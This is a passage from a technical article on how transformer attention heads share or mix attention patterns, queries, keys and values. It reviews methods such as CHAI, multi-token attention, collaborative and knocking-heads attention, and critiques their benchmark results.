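| 2 | Nonlinear mixing | 34.63 |

Four shared tables are as good as eight separate ones, and even two are only 1 to 3% worse. But the heads need to use the tables differently. In a test with two noisy tables, perplexity rose from 34.96 to 36.28 when every local head had the same coefficients, so that the layer used a single pattern apart from the noise. A perplexity of 36.28 is about 6% worse than the standard model's, a modest loss given that the heads then differed only in their value and output matrices.

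Accounting for 95% of the variation in the attention tables took 895 principal components (independent directions of variation) in the nonlinear model with two global tables, compared with 296 in the standard model, so sharing did not make the heads more alike. This suggests that training standard heads separately does not by itself make them diverse.

The savings carried over to translation. A model with four global tables scored 29.34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 29.38 for a standard model with 16 heads. However, these models are small by current standards, and they were trained with sharing from the start.

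### Sharing patterns in a finished model

Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024), in *CHAI* (Clustered Head Attention), tested whether heads that trained separately can share a pattern afterwards. The method sorts the heads of each layer into groups with similar patterns, computes one head's pattern per group, and uses that pattern for the rest of the group. If heads 1, 2 and 3 form a group represented by head 1, column 1 of the composition map has a 1 in all three rows, and columns 2 and 3 contain only zeros.

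The method needs no retraining. Agarwal and colleagues ran each model on 1,024 text samples to decide how many groups to divide each layer's heads into. For each new text, the model runs all its heads on the first five tokens, groups the heads by their attention patterns, and keeps those groups for the rest of the text.

In one layer of LLaMA-7B, the 32 heads formed three groups, with correlations above 0.95 within each. Heads in the first layer had little in common, and similarity increased in later layers. The groups also changed from text to text, although they changed little after the fifth token of a given text. Using the same groups for every text lowered accuracy more:

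| Test (LLaMA-7B) | Standard | Same groups for every text | New groups for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 79.8% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| HellaSwag | 76.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.5% | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| BoolQ | 76.0% | 75.2% | 76.1% |

With heads grouped anew for each text, the larger LLaMA-33B lost at most 0.2 points on any of the five tests. For LLaMA-7B, the method cut the memory for stored keys and values by up to 21% and produced the first token up to 1.7 times as fast.

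The patterns are similar partly because many heads in LLaMA-7B put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Two heads that share this sink will have highly correlated patterns even if they attend to different tokens when relevant ones are present.

### Sharing a list of tokens

More recent methods for long texts usually share a selection of tokens rather than a full pattern. One head, or a pool of heads, selects the tokens, and each head then computes its own weights on them. Two heads can share a selection even when their patterns differ. For example, if they give four tokens weights of (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.70, 0.05, 0.05), keeping only the first two tokens loses just 10% of each head's attention, but giving one head the other's weights would change what it reads considerably.

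In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much the heads in Llama-3.1-8B attend to the same tokens. They took the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most in a text of about 8,000 tokens, then added up another head's attention on them. The totals were very high in every layer except the first, and substantial overlap remained after they removed attention sinks. But the text came from a test that hides a single fact in filler, which makes overlap more likely.

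One method averages the heads' queries and keys to form one pooled head and uses that head's attention to rank blocks of tokens. Each head then attends to the top-ranked blocks, and heads that spread their attention more widely attend to more of them. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.2 with one pooled head for all 32 heads, skipping 69% of the attention computation, compared with 89.5 with full attention.

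Other models lost accuracy, so using one ranking for a whole layer works better in some models than in others. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four pooled heads, and its accuracy fell from 87.9 to 87.3. The 70-billion-parameter Llama used one pooled head for 64 heads, and its accuracy fell from 65.0 to 62.2, though the two other sparse methods in that comparison did worse.

Researchers also disagree about how much heads overlap. *Less Is More* (2025) compared the 32 heads in a layer of Qwen3-8B after the model had written about 20,000 tokens on a mathematics problem. The heads' top 4,000 or so tokens overlapped substantially, so the paper's method chooses one set of tokens for all the heads. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about a fifth of their tokens, so only an overlap well above that is good evidence that the heads favor the same tokens. By contrast, *Token Sparse Attention* (2026)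 shows that heads in the same layer rank different tokens as important, and its method lets each head choose its own.

Both findings can hold if a large shared list contains most of the tokens that each head uses, but the heads rank those tokens differently. The size of the list also matters, because a long list can include tokens that only one head uses.

#### Does the grouping stay the same?

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Prefilling for Long-Context LLMs via Sparse Pattern Sharing*, report that similarity between heads is "remarkably consistent across diverse inputs". Their method computes full attention for only a few heads and reuses the resulting sparse patterns for others. *VSPrefill* (2026) reports that patterns change with the input in Qwen3-4B. These results are compatible, because two heads' patterns can change from text to text and remain similar on each one.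 In Qwen3-4B, heads that shared keys and values had similar patterns, while patterns differed between groups.

The result for CHAI is harder to reconcile with stable similarity, because the groups in LLaMA-7B changed with the text and keeping them fixed reduced accuracy. But the methods compare different things. CHAI groups heads by their attention weights and then replaces those weights, whereas a method that shares only the choice of tokens can tolerate larger differences between heads.

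#### Reuse across layers

Later layers can also reuse a choice of tokens made in an earlier layer. *UniPrefill* (2026) selects important tokens at layers with full attention and skips the rest in the layers that follow. It reports up to 2.1 times faster processing of the prompt "with negligible accuracy loss" on RULER. The composition map doesn't cover this kind of sharing, because it only connects heads in the same layer. UniPrefill's method also assumes that later layers need the same tokens. *Token Sparse Attention* argues against keeping one set throughout, because the important tokens can change from layer to layer, so its heads choose again at different layers.

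### Do heads with the same pattern do the same job?

If heads can share an attention pattern with little harm to the model's performance, their layer can use fewer QK circuits. The heads may still do different jobs, because their OV circuits can write different things. In the apple example, heads 2 and 3 could have exactly the same pattern, yet one would promote "apple" and the other "fruit". In GPT-2 small, heads 10.0 and 10.7 both attend to names but have opposite effects on the answer.

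Agarwal and colleagues ran a test that bears on this question. CHAI normally lets each head keep its own values. When they made every head in a group use the representative's values as well, LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell much further:

| Test | Standard | Shared patterns | Shared patterns and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 47.5% | 47.0% | 41.3% |
| PIQA | 79.8% | 77.8% | 61.9% |

PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing would score 50%. Sharing values wiped out more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

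The lost accuracy suggests that heads with similar patterns write different things, but reusing value vectors can reduce accuracy even when two heads have identical OV circuits. Suppose head 1 multiplies its input by 2 to get a value and then by 3 to get its output, while head 2 multiplies by −2 and then by −3. Both circuits multiply by 6. If head 2 receives head 1's value but keeps its own output matrix, it multiplies the input by $2 \times (-3) = -6$, so its output has the wrong sign. The paper describes reusing the value vectors and does not mention changing the output matrices, so some of the lost accuracy may come from this mismatch.

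A fairer test would replace a head's whole OV circuit with the representative's. If accuracy did not drop, the heads would be interchangeable on those texts. Pruning, which removes whole heads, does not test this, because a model may stay accurate without a head that does something no other head does.

Two heads may match exactly in both circuits' effects on one text but differ on another. For example, both may attend to the same attention sink and write almost nothing on the first text, then attend to different tokens and write different things on the second. This would also help explain why the groups in LLaMA-7B depend on the text.

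## Many heads' attention patterns used by one head

One head can also use the attention patterns of several others. In the composition map, this many-to-one sharing appears as a row with several large entries. Xiao and colleagues propose this sharing for a head that would write the right output but attends to the wrong token. Such a head can "borrow" attention weights from heads that attend to the right one.

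A single lending head would be enough if it always found the right token. But different heads may find it in different texts, in which case the borrowing head should combine their patterns with something like "or", using whichever one works. The right token may also have to meet several conditions at once, with a different head detecting each, which calls for something like "and".

In the first case, head 3 names categories but gives the right token a weight of only 0.05, and its row in the map is $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. In one text, head 1 gives the right token 0.8 and head 2 gives it 0.1, and in another text these weights are swapped. Head 3's weight on the right token rises to 0.50 in both texts. However, a fixed map also passes on mistakes. If head 2 puts its other 0.9 on a single wrong token in the first text, head 3 gives that token at least 0.45. A map computed from the input, as in the Compose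 function, can avoid this by lowering the coefficient of the head that fails.

### The "burger" example

Xiao and colleagues traced one case in DCPythia-6.9B, the mixed model they compared with Pythia. The text begins "Michelle has a burger. Helen has a papaya. Carol has a cannon." It then continues "Michelle owns a kind of", and the right next word is "food". At the word "of", the model has to find "burger" among the three objects and identify its category.

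They first used integrated gradients to find the head that mattered most for the answer, and this identified head 11 of layer 16. The method estimates a component's contribution by adding up the output's gradient as the component's activation moves from a baseline to its actual value. To check what this head writes, they took the vectors of various words after the first MLP, passed them through the head's OV circuit and listed the ten tokens with the highest logits. Head 11 turned objects into their categories, but heads 2 and 17 in the same layer did not.

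| Head in layer 16 | Where it attends from "of" before mixing | What its OV circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "burger" | tends to copy the word |
| 11 | mostly "cannon" | turns an object into its category |
| 17 | "burger" | does not produce the category |

Before mixing, none of these heads has both the right pattern and the right OV circuit. But the mixing after the softmax sharply raises head 11's weight on "burger", which replaces "cannon" as the token the head attends to most.

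Xiao and colleagues split the new weight into the five terms of the Compose function: the original weight, a low-rank branch and a gate for the query, and a low-rank branch and a gate for the key. The key's low-rank branch contributed most. It combined weights from all the heads in the layer, mainly heads 2 and 17, and passed the result to several heads, including head 11.

The copying head was a complication. The same branch also raised head 2's weight on "burger", which would have made the model more likely to repeat "burger". The query's gate for head 2 was negative, however, and lowered that weight again. (The appendix once labels this term with the symbol for the query's low-rank branch, but the negative value it points to is in the gate.)

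A small map with invented numbers shows how these effects fit together. The rows and columns stand for heads 2, 11 and 17, in that order:

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 0.45 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If the three heads start with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 on "burger", they have 0.35, 0.50 and 0.40 after mixing. The middle row shows many-to-one sharing, because head 11 uses the patterns of both other heads. The last column shows one-to-many sharing, because head 17's pattern goes into heads 2 and 11. The 0.45 on the diagonal is self-inhibition, a kind of gating that weakens a head's own pattern. If head 11 gave "cannon" 0.3 and the other two heads gave it 0.1 each, the same map would raise head 11's weight on "cannon" only to 0.38, below its 0.50 on "burger".

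Lowering head 2's attention weights does not reduce what head 11 receives from head 2, because every branch of the Compose function reads the original weights. The layer can therefore use head 2's attention pattern in head 11 while reducing head 2's own output.

#### What each token contributes

The model computes the key's coefficients from the vector at "burger". In a language model, that vector cannot contain information from later text, so the coefficients are set before the question appears. They can still reflect what kind of word "burger" is. Xiao and colleagues observed that the coefficients for reading from heads 2 and 17 were generally larger at nouns such as "burger" and "Michelle" than at "kind" or "of".

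The query's coefficients come from "of". Because "of" follows "a kind", they can reflect the need for a category. Xiao and colleagues give this as the reason the query's side turns down the copying head. An easy test would be to end the text with "Michelle owns a", where copying "burger" would be correct. If they are right, the gate for head 2 should then be less negative.

#### How much one example can support

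The account is based on one example, which Xiao and colleagues traced using attribution and plots of the weights. They did not remove the mixing to see whether the model would still answer "food".

A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so without the borrowed weight head 11 would write less about "burger". The model's answer might not change, because other heads and later layers also contribute to it. A direct test would set head 11's coefficients for heads 2 and 17 to zero for this pair of tokens and measure how far the logit of "food" falls. Zeroing other coefficients of similar size would provide a comparison.

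It is also unclear how often the model relies on borrowing. Head 11 sometimes attends to the right object by itself, and the case study covers a text in which it did not.

### Seventy-four tasks of the same kind

The example comes from a set of 74 tasks, with 888 examples in total. Each task combines a way of finding a token with something to do to it:

| What to find | What to do with it | Example | Answer |
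|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's city | Name its country | Vancouver attracts Steven, who yearns for the city in … | Canada |
| The same person's object | Name its use | Barbara has chalk, so she has a thing that can … | write |
| The other person's object | Copy it | Nancy has a bee, and Kenneth does not own … | bee |
| The odd one out | Give its opposite | Of "heavy", "dishonest" and "weighty", the opposite of the odd one out is … | honest |

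Xiao and colleagues expected standard models to do poorly on these tasks, because each standard head ties one QK circuit to one OV circuit. A standard model would need a suitable head for every combination of the two, or several layers working in sequence. With mixing, a layer could combine a few searches with a few transformations in different ways depending on the text.

With two to seven solved examples in the prompt, Pythia-6.9B answered 31.9% correctly and DCPythia-6.9B answered 39.0% correctly. DCPythia-6.9B's perplexity was 7.36, which is 27% lower than Pythia-6.9B's 10.05. On ordinary text, it was about 5% lower.

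The large drop in perplexity fits the idea that mixing helps most when a task needs an unusual combination of circuits. But DCPythia-6.9B is a better language model in general, and it has attention windows and normalised queries and keys, which Pythia-6.9B lacks. Pythia-12B would be a useful control because its perplexity on ordinary text is close to DCPythia-6.9B's. If it also scored about 39%, general quality would be enough to explain the gain. The tasks also partly motivated the mixed model's design, so they are not an independent test of it.

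Xiao and colleagues compared the circuits within each layer of the two models and found that the QK circuits were much more varied in DCPythia, while the OV circuits were only moderately more varied. We would expect this if heads can use one another's attention patterns, since a layer then needs fewer heads that search in the same way. The support is indirect, because the comparison doesn't show that the model uses the extra variety for sharing patterns.

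### Giving a head another head's attention

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) later tested borrowed attention by intervening in a standard model with no mixing. It expanded the synthetic tasks to 384, with 4,608 examples. GPT-4 averaged 71.5% accuracy but scored below 40% on the hardest type of task, which requires two relations other than simple identity and includes a negation, such as asking what kind of thing someone *doesn't* have.

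They then studied Vicuna-33B, an open model with 60 layers of 52 heads. Using attribution, they identified several classes of heads that contributed to the answers. Some of these heads put clearly less attention on the right token in the hardest tasks than in the easiest, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

Two interventions tested this:

1. The strong intervention set a head's weight on the right token to 1 and all its other weights to 0.
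2. The weak intervention replaced the head's weights with those of whichever other head in the model best matched the desired pattern.

The strong intervention, applied to several classes of heads at once, raised Vicuna-33B's accuracy to near that of Llama-3-70B, which has about twice as many parameters, and above it on generation tasks with a negation. So these heads can write something useful when they attend to the right token. The weak intervention also raised accuracy, but by less. Ni and colleagues conclude that some of the model's heads can already attend correctly, but that those heads don't connect to the rest of the circuit.

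This supports the premise behind many-to-one sharing better than the "burger" example does, because changing the attention changed the answers. But it doesn't show that a composition map could achieve the same gain. The researchers already knew the right token when they chose each replacement from more than 3,000 heads, some of which will attend to that token by coincidence. The replacement could also come from any layer, even a later one. A composition map can use only the heads in its own layer and must set its coefficients without knowing the answer.

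### When one token has to satisfy two heads

Heads 2 and 17 in the "burger" example found the same token, and the sum did not require them to agree. A conjunction does require agreement. Take the text "Michelle has a burger and a violin. Helen has a papaya and a cannon." The question is which food Michelle has. Head 1 looks for Michelle's possessions and head 2 looks for food, and each gives a score of 3 to a match and 0 to anything else:

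| Token | Head 1's score | Head 2's score | Weight after adding the scores | Average of the two heads' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burger | 3 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| violin | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| papaya | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| cannon | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Adding the scores gives "burger" 20 times the weight of a token that meets only one condition. Averaging the weights gives it less than twice the weight of such a token, and "violin" and "papaya" together get half of the total weight.

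The same arithmetic is familiar from energy-based models, which make a configuration more probable the lower its energy $E$ is, in proportion to $e^{-E}$. A softmax does this with tokens if the score is the energy with its sign reversed. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, explain how to combine such models:

- **And:** add the energies. The total is low only where both are low.
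- **Or:** add the unnormalised probabilities, $e^{-E_1} + e^{-E_2}$. The sum is large where either term is large.
- **Not:** subtract one energy from another, which picks out what fits the second model but not the first.

*Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) applied the same rules to images, for example by combining separate models of "smiling" and "black hair" to generate faces with both.

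Mixing attention weights differs slightly from this "or", because each head applies its own softmax before the layer adds the results. Each head's weights therefore have the same total before mixing, however high its scores are. Adding the terms before normalising would let a head with very high scores dominate, as happens in Bayes-softmax, which uses one denominator for all heads.

The "and" is also looser than a logical "and". Dai and Du illustrate it with energies that are 0 inside a set and large outside it, so an excellent fit to one condition can't make up for failing another. With attention scores, a high score from one head can make up for a low score from another. If head 1 gave "violin" a score of 9 instead of 3, the total for "violin" would be 9 against 6 for "burger", and "violin" would receive 95% of the attention even though it isn't food.

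The difference between scores and weights is clearest in subtraction. A layer can find something Michelle owns that is not food by subtracting head 2's scores from head 1's, which gives "violin" a weight of 0.91 and "papaya" almost none. Subtracting the weights instead gives "violin" 0.45 and "papaya" −0.45, although the head only needed to ignore "papaya".

A standard head can already combine two conditions. Its score is a dot product, so one part of the query can match the owner while another part matches the kind of object, and the two contributions add up. Mixing scores widens the QK circuit, which allows more conditions. Mixing scores may have helped less than mixing weights in the T5 and 405M experiments partly because a single head can already combine some conditions without it.

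### Multi-token attention

Golovneva and colleagues designed multi-token attention for searches that depend on more than one token. Their example is the question "Where did Alice see the rabbit?" One standard head can find "Alice" and another can find "rabbit", but no step in the layer checks whether the two words occur together. Their design adds two operations that could help, only one of which mixes heads.

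**Head mixing** applies a fixed 2 × 2 composition map to the attention weights of each pair of heads. This map has the same form as the two-head map for mutual excitation and inhibition, and the paper calls its four coefficients a kernel. In a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the kernels add only 768 parameters to about 877 million.

**The key-query convolution** works within a single head, before the softmax. It replaces each score with a weighted sum of the scores of nearby pairs of tokens:

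$$s'_{ij} = \sum_{a=0}^{5} \sum_{b=-5}^{5} \theta_{ab}\, \frac{q_{i-a} \cdot k_{j-b}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's learned kernel. The sum covers the current query and the five before it, and up to five keys on either side of token $j$, excluding future keys.

Head mixing combines the attention that two heads give to the same pair of tokens. If one head searches for "Alice" and another for "rabbit", head mixing alone can't detect that both words are in the same sentence, because neither token matches both searches. It could do so only if earlier layers had already gathered both words into one token's vector. The convolution, however, can add the score for "Alice" to the score for "rabbit" when the two are close together. Because head mixing comes after the softmax, positive coefficients make it work like "or", so a token gets a high weight if either head attends to it strongly.

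The paper's clearest test of conjunction uses the convolution alone. A small transformer was given up to 50 blocks of five or eight random letters, followed by two question letters, and had to find the only block that contained both. Standard attention often failed. Its error averaged 58% in one version of the task, and its results varied widely between training runs. With the convolution, the error was close to zero in every version. This is good evidence that combining scores can solve a conjunction, but the experiment did not test mixing heads.

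#### What head mixing adds

In the 880M language model, nearly all of the full design's improvement in perplexity depends on head mixing. The versions with and without head mixing both normalise each head's output. Doubling every coefficient in a head's row doubles its output, but the normalisation then undoes the change. Scaling heads therefore can't explain the improvement, so it has to come from the off-diagonal coefficients, which carry one head's attention into another.

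The order of the operations made little difference to perplexity:

| Convolution | Head mixing | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the softmax | After the softmax | 11.09 | 11.16 |
| Before the softmax | Before the softmax | 11.10 | 11.20 |
| After the softmax | After the softmax | 11.11 | 11.19 |

Moving head mixing before the softmax did not improve average perplexity, which suggests that the model doesn't mainly use mixing to find tokens that satisfy two heads' criteria. However, the average could hide an effect on the few tokens whose prediction depends on such a search.

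The full design did much better than the standard model at retrieving several facts from a long text. With four facts hidden in about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 56.4% for the standard model, 65.1% for the full design, and 92.6% for the full design without the normalisation. These tests do not separate the effect of head mixing from that of the convolution. But Golovneva and colleagues show one convolution kernel that concentrates attention on the hidden fact by strengthening matches between a sequence of queries and a similar sequence of keys, so at least some of the improvement probably comes from the convolution.

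#### What the trained kernels look like

Some of the head-mixing kernels stayed close to a scaled identity, so each head mostly kept its own pattern. Another common kernel, which Golovneva and colleagues call "contrasting", subtracts one head's attention weights from another's. They don't report how many kernels subtract, or how often two heads subtract from each other, which would be mutual inhibition.

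A row such as $(1, -0.5)$ does the same thing as a head in a Differential Transformer with $\lambda = 0.5$, since both patterns multiply the values of the first head. But multi-token attention does not fix the signs of the coefficients. The kernels began as the identity, with no interaction between heads, and training could have made every coefficient positive, yet subtraction was common. Starting every kernel in the design at 0.3, so that each head began by adding to its partner, gave a worse model, though that change also affected the convolution.

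In models without normalisation, the coefficients also grew from layer to layer. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that heads in later layers need larger outputs to have an effect, because the residual stream they add to is larger. The growth disappeared with normalisation, which cancels any overall scaling.

With groups of two, a head can use the attention pattern of only one other head. These kernels therefore can't show whether a model would learn to use two heads' patterns in a third, as in the "burger" example.

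## Mixing queries, keys and values instead of attention patterns

Pattern mixing is slow because it has to combine the largest arrays in the layer, the attention tables of all the heads. Heads can instead share the vectors that produce those tables. In the simplest version, the layer replaces each head's keys and values with weighted sums of all the heads' keys and values, then runs ordinary attention:

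$$\tilde k_j^h = \sum_g C_{hg}\, k_j^g, \qquad \tilde v_j^h = \sum_g D_{hg}\, v_j^g$$

Fast kernels such as FlashAttention work without modification, because the queries, keys and values are mixed before the kernel starts and no step uses two heads' attention patterns at once.

The mixing itself also takes less computation. Mixing keys takes $H^2 d_k$ multiplications per token, while mixing scores takes $H^2$ per pair of tokens. With 32 heads, keys of 128 numbers and 2,048 tokens, that is about 268 million multiplications for keys and 4.3 billion for scores, and the gap widens as the text gets longer.

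### What mixing vectors can and cannot reproduce

With mixed keys, head $h$'s score becomes

$$\frac{q_i^h \cdot \tilde k_j^h}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sum_g C_{hg}\, \frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^g}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This formula uses $q_i^h$ where score mixing uses $q_i^g$, so head $h$ compares its own query with the other heads' keys and does not receive the other heads' patterns. *Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* arranges these pairings in a grid, with a row for each head's queries and a column for each head's keys. Standard attention uses only the diagonal, where each head's queries are paired with its own keys.

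Suppose two heads have queries and keys that are single numbers. Head 1 has a query of 1 and keys of 0 and 1 for two tokens, so its scores are (0, 1). Head 2 has a query of −2 and keys of −1 and 0, so its scores are (2, 0). Adding head 2's scores to head 1's gives (2, 1), so head 1 now attends more to the first token than the second, as head 2 does. Adding head 2's keys to head 1's instead gives head 1 scores of (−1, 1), so it attends even less to the first token than it did originally.

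Mixing keys also leaves each score table with a rank of at most $d_k$, so it does not remove the bottleneck that Bhojanapalli and colleagues described. With fixed coefficients, a layer with mixed keys is a standard layer, because $\sum_g C_{hg} W_K^g$ is another key matrix of the usual size. The same is true of mixed values and the value matrices.

Mixing values can't always reproduce the effect of mixing attention weights. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* that the two are equally expressive because the output matrix can make up the difference, but a small case shows otherwise. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and each of two heads copies one of them. If head 2 uses head 1's attention weights, the heads copy both numbers from the token that head 1 attends to. If the heads mix values instead,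 head 1 still carries only one number from that token, such as the sum of the two, and no output matrix can recover both from it.

Fixed linear mixing of keys and values therefore adds nothing to what a standard layer can compute. It can still help if it makes training easier, saves parameters or memory, or comes with a nonlinear step.

### Grouped-query attention

Many current language models already share keys and values across heads, though their purpose is to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which can take a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention divides the heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values, so a model with 32 heads in four groups stores four sets instead of 32.

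Each head keeps its own queries, so heads in a group can attend to different tokens. If two tokens have keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a head with the query $(3, 0)$ attends more to the first and a head with the query $(0, 3)$ attends more to the second. No head contributes to another's pattern, and the composition map is the identity. CHAI's heads do the reverse by sharing a pattern and keeping their own values.

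### Collaborative attention

In *Multi-Head Attention*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) started from evidence that heads look for similar things. They compared heads by their QK circuits, because two heads can compute the same scores from queries and keys that look unrelated (applying the same rotation to both leaves every dot product unchanged). In BERT-base, individual heads used most of their 64 dimensions. But about a third of the 768 dimensions captured almost all of the variation in the sum of all 12 heads' circuits in a layer.

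Their layer computes one long query $\tilde q_i$ and one long key $\tilde k_j$ for all heads. Each head has a mixing vector $m^h$ that sets how much each dimension counts in its score:

$$s_{ij}^h \;\propto\; \sum_r m_r^h\, \tilde q_{ir}\, \tilde k_{jr}$$

Suppose the products $\tilde q_{ir}\tilde k_{jr}$ for three shared dimensions are 2, 2 and 3. A head with the mixing vector $(1, 1, 0)$ gets a score of 4, and a head with $(0, 1, 1)$ gets 5. Both heads use the second dimension, but the layer learns and stores it only once.

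Collaborative attention is the same as standard attention if each mixing vector has ones in its head's own block of dimensions and zeros elsewhere. If head $h$'s vector instead has the value $C_{hg}$ throughout each head $g$'s block, it is exactly score mixing with the map $C$. Unlike the key mixing above, collaborative attention can therefore reproduce fixed score mixing, and it can also weight each dimension separately. However, every head has to compute a dot product over the full shared length.

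The main test was English-to-German translation with a six-layer model that had eight heads per layer. The table shows BLEU scores (higher is better) for different total key lengths.

| Total key length | BLEU, standard | BLEU, collaborative | Training hours, standard | Training hours, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.40 | 27.58 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| 256 | 27.10 | 27.41 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
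| 128 | 26.89 | 27.40 | 17.3 | 18.4 |
| 64 | 26.77 | 27.31 | 16.9 | 17.9 |

The collaborative model matches the full standard model with keys a quarter as long. This removes over a third of the attention parameters, but it shrinks the whole model only from 60.9 to 53.8 million parameters and saves no training time. Shortening the keys does fairly little harm even without sharing, since the standard model loses only 0.63 BLEU when its keys are cut to an eighth of their length.

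Cordonnier and colleagues also converted trained models, using a tensor decomposition to find shared dimensions. The conversion is exact if the shared length is at least the heads' combined length. After some further fine-tuning, BERT-base's average score on a set of language tasks fell from 83.0 to 82.5 at half the combined length, 81.7 at a third and 77.6 at a sixth. Heads trained separately evidently share many features, but the dimensions beyond the first third still matter somewhat.

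*Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* reports a small-scale rerun on translation data in which collaborative and talking-heads attention both had a loss of 5.24, compared with 5.77 for standard attention. But all five older alternatives in that test scored between 5.03 and 5.27, including some that do not mix heads, so a poorly tuned baseline may explain more of the gap than any particular kind of sharing.

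### Knocking-heads attention

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knocking-Heads Attention*, keep each head's own matrices and add one small matrix that all heads in the layer share. For values, the linear version is

$$\tilde v_j^h = T\, v_j^h$$

with the same $T$ for every head. Queries and keys can have shared matrices too. The matrices start as the identity, so training begins with ordinary heads. A random start gave a much higher loss.

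A second version replaces $T$ with a small gated network, $\tilde v = 2\,W_{\text{down}}\big(W_{\text{up}} v \odot \sigma(W_{\text{gate}} v)\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. $W_{\text{gate}}$ starts at zero, so every gate initially equals ½. The factor of 2 cancels this, so the network initially passes values through unchanged.

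Zhou and colleagues describe this as communication between heads, but no head's vector enters another's. The off-diagonal entries of $T$ mix the dimensions within one head's value. Removing head 1 from the trained model would not change what head 2 computes. The heads affect each other only through joint training, because every head's errors help to shape $T$.

A test with different numbers of key-value heads helps to separate sharing from the rest of the design. The models had 32 query heads and trained on 75 billion tokens:

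| Key-value heads | Standard loss | Linear version | Network version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.864 | 1.857 | 1.846 |
| 2 | 1.855 | 1.845 | 1.835 |
| 4 | 1.856 | 1.838 | 1.832 |
| 8 | 1.851 | 1.841 | 1.832 |
| 16 | 1.849 | 1.832 | 1.833 |
| 32 | 1.846 | 1.834 | 1.830 |

The network acts only on values, so with one key-value head it has nothing to share. It still lowers the loss by 0.018, compared with 0.024 for four heads and 0.016 for 32. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from the extra nonlinear step. (The linear version is a less clean test, because its query matrix still serves all 32 query heads.)

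In the linear version too, mixing the values helps more than mixing the keys or queries. With four key-value heads, a shared matrix on the values alone gave a loss of 1.839, compared with 1.848 on the keys alone and 1.849 on the queries alone. Mixing all three gave 1.838.

The largest experiment used a model with 6.1 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, trained on a trillion tokens. The baseline used grouped-query attention with 32 query heads and four key-value heads. Adding the network lowered the final loss by 0.015 and made sudden jumps in the loss much rarer. The average score on 19 tests rose from 49.13 to 50.39. Reading comprehension improved by 4.3 points and coding by 3.9, while professional knowledge fell by 0.4.

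The learned mixing matrices $T$ for values had low diagonals in every layer, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as aggressive sharing between heads. A low diagonal shows only that $T$ has moved away from the identity. In the linear version, each head's own value matrix can absorb $T$ after training, so the same finished model can be written with a different $T$ or without one.

### Explicit multi-head attention

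Peng and colleagues use the key and value mixing from the start of this section, so one head's vectors do enter another's. They then rescale each head's output to a standard size, as in the Differential Transformer. They trained models with the architecture of LLaMA-3.2-1B on 500 billion tokens and averaged accuracy over six multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 45.88% |
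| Standard, with rescaled head outputs | 45.67% |
| Differential | 46.36% |
| Explicit multi-head | 46.39% |

The gain over the standard model is half a point, and the differential model does equally well. Accuracy rose on four of the six tests and fell by 1.2 and 1.9 points on the other two.

The rescaling comes after the value mixing, so the mixing matrices still fold into the key and value matrices. The model in the second row can compute every function that the model in the last row can. The 0.7-point difference between them must come from training (or from chance, since the table shows one run of each).

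The learning rate may be part of the explanation. Each design trained at the highest rate that kept it stable. Explicit multi-head attention remained stable at 0.003, while the others became unstable above 0.001. But it also had the lowest loss in shorter runs of 50 billion tokens in which every design used a rate of 0.001, so the higher rate is probably not the whole explanation.

Mixing is more clearly useful for saving memory. A model can store the keys and values of a few heads and rebuild the others as weighted sums. Peng and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has four key-value heads per layer. They stored only two and rebuilt all four, which halves the memory for keys and values. They found the weights for the sums by decomposing the trained matrices, then trained the model further.

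| Model | Average on reasoning tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.68 | 65.12 |
| Further training, no compression | 54.39 | 50.48 |
| Compression, then further training | 47.89 | 43.68 |
| Compression, a trillion extra tokens, then further training | 52.36 | 46.89 |

The paper compares the compressed model with the second row, which gives a drop of 2.0 points on average and 3.6 in mathematics. But the further training had already lowered the uncompressed model's average by 4.3 points, probably because the new data were worse than the original. The experiment doesn't show how much compression would lower the scores of a model that had not already been weakened.

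### Interleaved head attention

Duvvuri and colleagues propose a layer that can compute more than a standard layer can. Each head builds $P$ pseudo-queries, $P$ pseudo-keys and $P$ pseudo-values, each a weighted sum of the original heads' vectors.

1. The layer replaces each token with $P$ consecutive copies, one for each pseudo-head. A text of $N$ tokens then has $NP$ positions.
2. Each head runs ordinary attention over all $NP$ positions.
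3. The layer combines the $P$ outputs for each token into one, using learned weights.

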